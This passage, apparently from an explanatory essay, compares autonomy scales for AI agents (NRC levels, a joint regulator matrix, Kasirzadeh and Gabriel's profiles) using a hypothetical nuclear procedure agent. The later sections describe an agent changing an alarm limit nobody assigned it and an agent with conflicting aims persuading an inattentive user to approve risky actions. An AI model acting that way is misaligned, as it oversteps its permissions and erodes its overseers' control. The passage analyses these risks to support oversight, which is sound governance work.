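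The scale also mixes authority with consequences. If the agent corrected only a spelling mistake, it would probably be at level 1, although it would need the same approval. A program that controlled the heating in an office block without anyone's help would be hard to place, because its effects suggest level 1 but nobody is making the decisions that level 1 is supposed to assist.

The protection system that trips the reactor is at the top of the NRC's five-level scale, autonomous operation, but at level 0 on the plan's AI scale because it doesn't use AI. A footnote in the plan reserves "autonomous" for systems in which training on data determines both when to act and what to do.

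The levels are mainly a rough guide to how much work the regulator itself will have to do. The plan says that higher levels may require greater regulatory scrutiny, without specifying how much. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, doubted that a single criterion could show how much scrutiny a system needs, because AI at a low level might deserve close scrutiny if it made forecasts about the plant. In its *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*, which records its replies to public comments, the NRC agreed that several criteria might be necessary and added a sentence saying so, but it kept the levels.

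Another objection, from Bradley Fox of the software company NuclearN.ai, was that inspectors might interpret the "could" in "could affect plant safety" in very different ways, since even a search tool arguably affects safety. The NRC declined to narrow the wording because it couldn't yet say which uses would need its approval. That is reasonable in a planning document, but two reviewers might therefore put the same search tool at different levels.

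In 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts dealt with part of the problem. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) merges the levels into two bands, one for AI that informs people's decisions and one for AI that largely replaces them. It then adds a second axis for how serious a failure would be, giving four regions:

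| | AI informs decisions | AI largely replaces decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could have a significant effect** | Region 3 | Region 4 |

Separating consequences from autonomy is a clear improvement. The regulators also consider whether a person can check the AI's output before anything acts on it. If a wrong oil pressure could damage a pump that matters to safety, the procedure agent belongs in region 3, because the supervisor has time to compare the correction with the manufacturer's manual. The agent would belong in region 4 if it installed the correction five seconds after announcing it, because people would not have time to check the correction even if they could in principle.

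The second axis still requires judgment, because a failure can affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine might then trip more often, causing more reactor trips and extra demands on the safety systems. The regulators do not say how to quantify such risks.

Later NRC documents have not developed the levels. The *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) covers the agency's own use of AI, and its only scale measures the agency's progress in adopting it. The slides *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) recommend choosing a form of guidance for each use of AI, such as online monitoring or cybersecurity. The NRC's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026) now replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" under an executive order, but states that the new term covers the same technologies.

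### Profiles with four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate an agent on four axes rather than two: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They combine the ratings into an "agentic profile" and apply the method to four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and a Waymo driverless car.

One autonomy scale for AI systems adapts the SAE levels of driving automation. The procedure agent is at A.3 because it does most of its work alone but needs a person for critical decisions. The reactor trip seems to be only at A.1, the level for a system that performs a single automated task. The scale therefore partly measures the range of an agent's work, as well as how freely the agent does that work.

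Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on the kind of environment. A simulation is the least consequential, and the physical world is the most. A "mediated" environment, where the agent affects the world only through people, falls in between.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Slight influence | Moderate influence | Near-complete control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
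| Through people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical world | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If operators read the procedure agent's new procedure and start the pump themselves, the agent works in a mediated environment and its efficacy may be E.2. If a computer-based procedure carries out the steps automatically, the same correction reaches the pump without an operator interpreting it, and the efficacy rises to E.3 or more. The agent and its need for approval are unchanged, but an operator no longer has the chance to notice that the pressure looks wrong.

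Like other scores that add up ranked levels, the matrix can give very different agents the same score. Except for agents that only observe, each step down or to the right adds one, so E.3 covers both near-complete control of a simulation and slight influence over the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting and offer the matrix as a rule of thumb.

Like most of the newer scales, theirs doesn't treat the highest level as the goal. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless designers contain the system's effects, limit its capabilities and make its aims robustly match people's.

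### One agent, many ratings

The table shows how the procedure agent is rated on the main scales. The third column shows whether an engineer can rate the agent's drafting separately from its installing on each scale.

| Scale | Rating | Drafting and installing separate? | If the supervisor doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level list | 5 | No | The agent waits |
| Four-stage model | High for information, analysis and action; low for decision | Yes | Depends on the decision level |
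| NRC's five levels | 3, operation by consent | No | The agent waits |
| Feng and colleagues | 4, approver | No | No general rule |
| Morris and colleagues | 2 if a person requests the draft, otherwise unclear | No | Not specified |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A2 | Different levels, but one overall rating | The agent may not install |
| *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* | Depends on how hard a correction it can make | Yes, as two tasks | Not relevant to the rating |
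| NRC levels for AI | Between 2 and 3 | Different levels, but one overall rating | Not specified |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 for autonomy, with three other ratings | No | Not specified |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent on four dimensions, but only one is autonomy, and that rating covers both drafting and installing. The older four-stage model rates each stage of work separately, so it would be more useful to a plant that wanted to let the agent draft freely while controlling what it installed.

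The AI scales come with few predictions about the people who supervise agents, and their predictions are mostly about risk. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* associates higher levels with greater risk. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 where an agent has many minor decisions to make. This sensible advice resembles what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for risky decisions in 2000. But its value depends on whether approvers read what they approve. Establishing that would require experiments in which people supervise the same agent at different levels.

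Feng and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a difference of one level always matters. AI companies' safety frameworks often treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. But an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs only a single click of approval to do so pose similar risks.

### When the agent chooses its own tasks

The older methods start from a list of functions or steps that designers drew up beforehand, but an AI agent may write its own list. An agent told to update the pump procedures might search the maintenance records, make a test copy of a procedure, discover that an alarm limit in another file also uses the old oil pressure, and change that limit. The supervisor's approval covers installing the procedure, but nobody assigned a level to changing the alarm limit because nobody expected the agent to do it.

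Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity describes this ability better than a level of automation. At GC.1 an agent pursues one goal fairly directly, and at GC.3 it breaks a complex goal into subgoals. At GC.5 it can also generate its own goals without a fixed bound and interpret vague instructions. The procedure agent is at about GC.3, while the reactor trip is at GC.1 at most. A designer can tell from the procedure agent's rating that a fixed task list will be incomplete, but not which tasks the agent will add.

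A designer can deal with this by basing permissions on effects instead of tasks. The agent could read any record and write any draft, but it would need approval to change anything that operators or equipment rely on, including alarm limits. The systems that store the procedures and limits should reject unapproved changes, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Scales that refer to consequential actions, such as A0 to A4, suit this approach, although someone still has to decide which effects are consequential.

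Letting the agent decide when to ask would weaken the approval rule, and Feng and colleagues recognise that an agent may not reliably know which actions need approval. At level 9 of the ten-level list, the computer decides whether to tell the operator what it has done. An agent that decides whether to ask has a similar power, but uses it before acting. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, a danger that a pump controller doesn't pose.

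The older scales divide work between a person and a machine, but Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user who approves the work may be another AI agent. If one agent requests the new oil pressure and approves a correction drafted by a second agent, the second agent is still at level 4. The operators who use the procedure could then be the first people to see the change.
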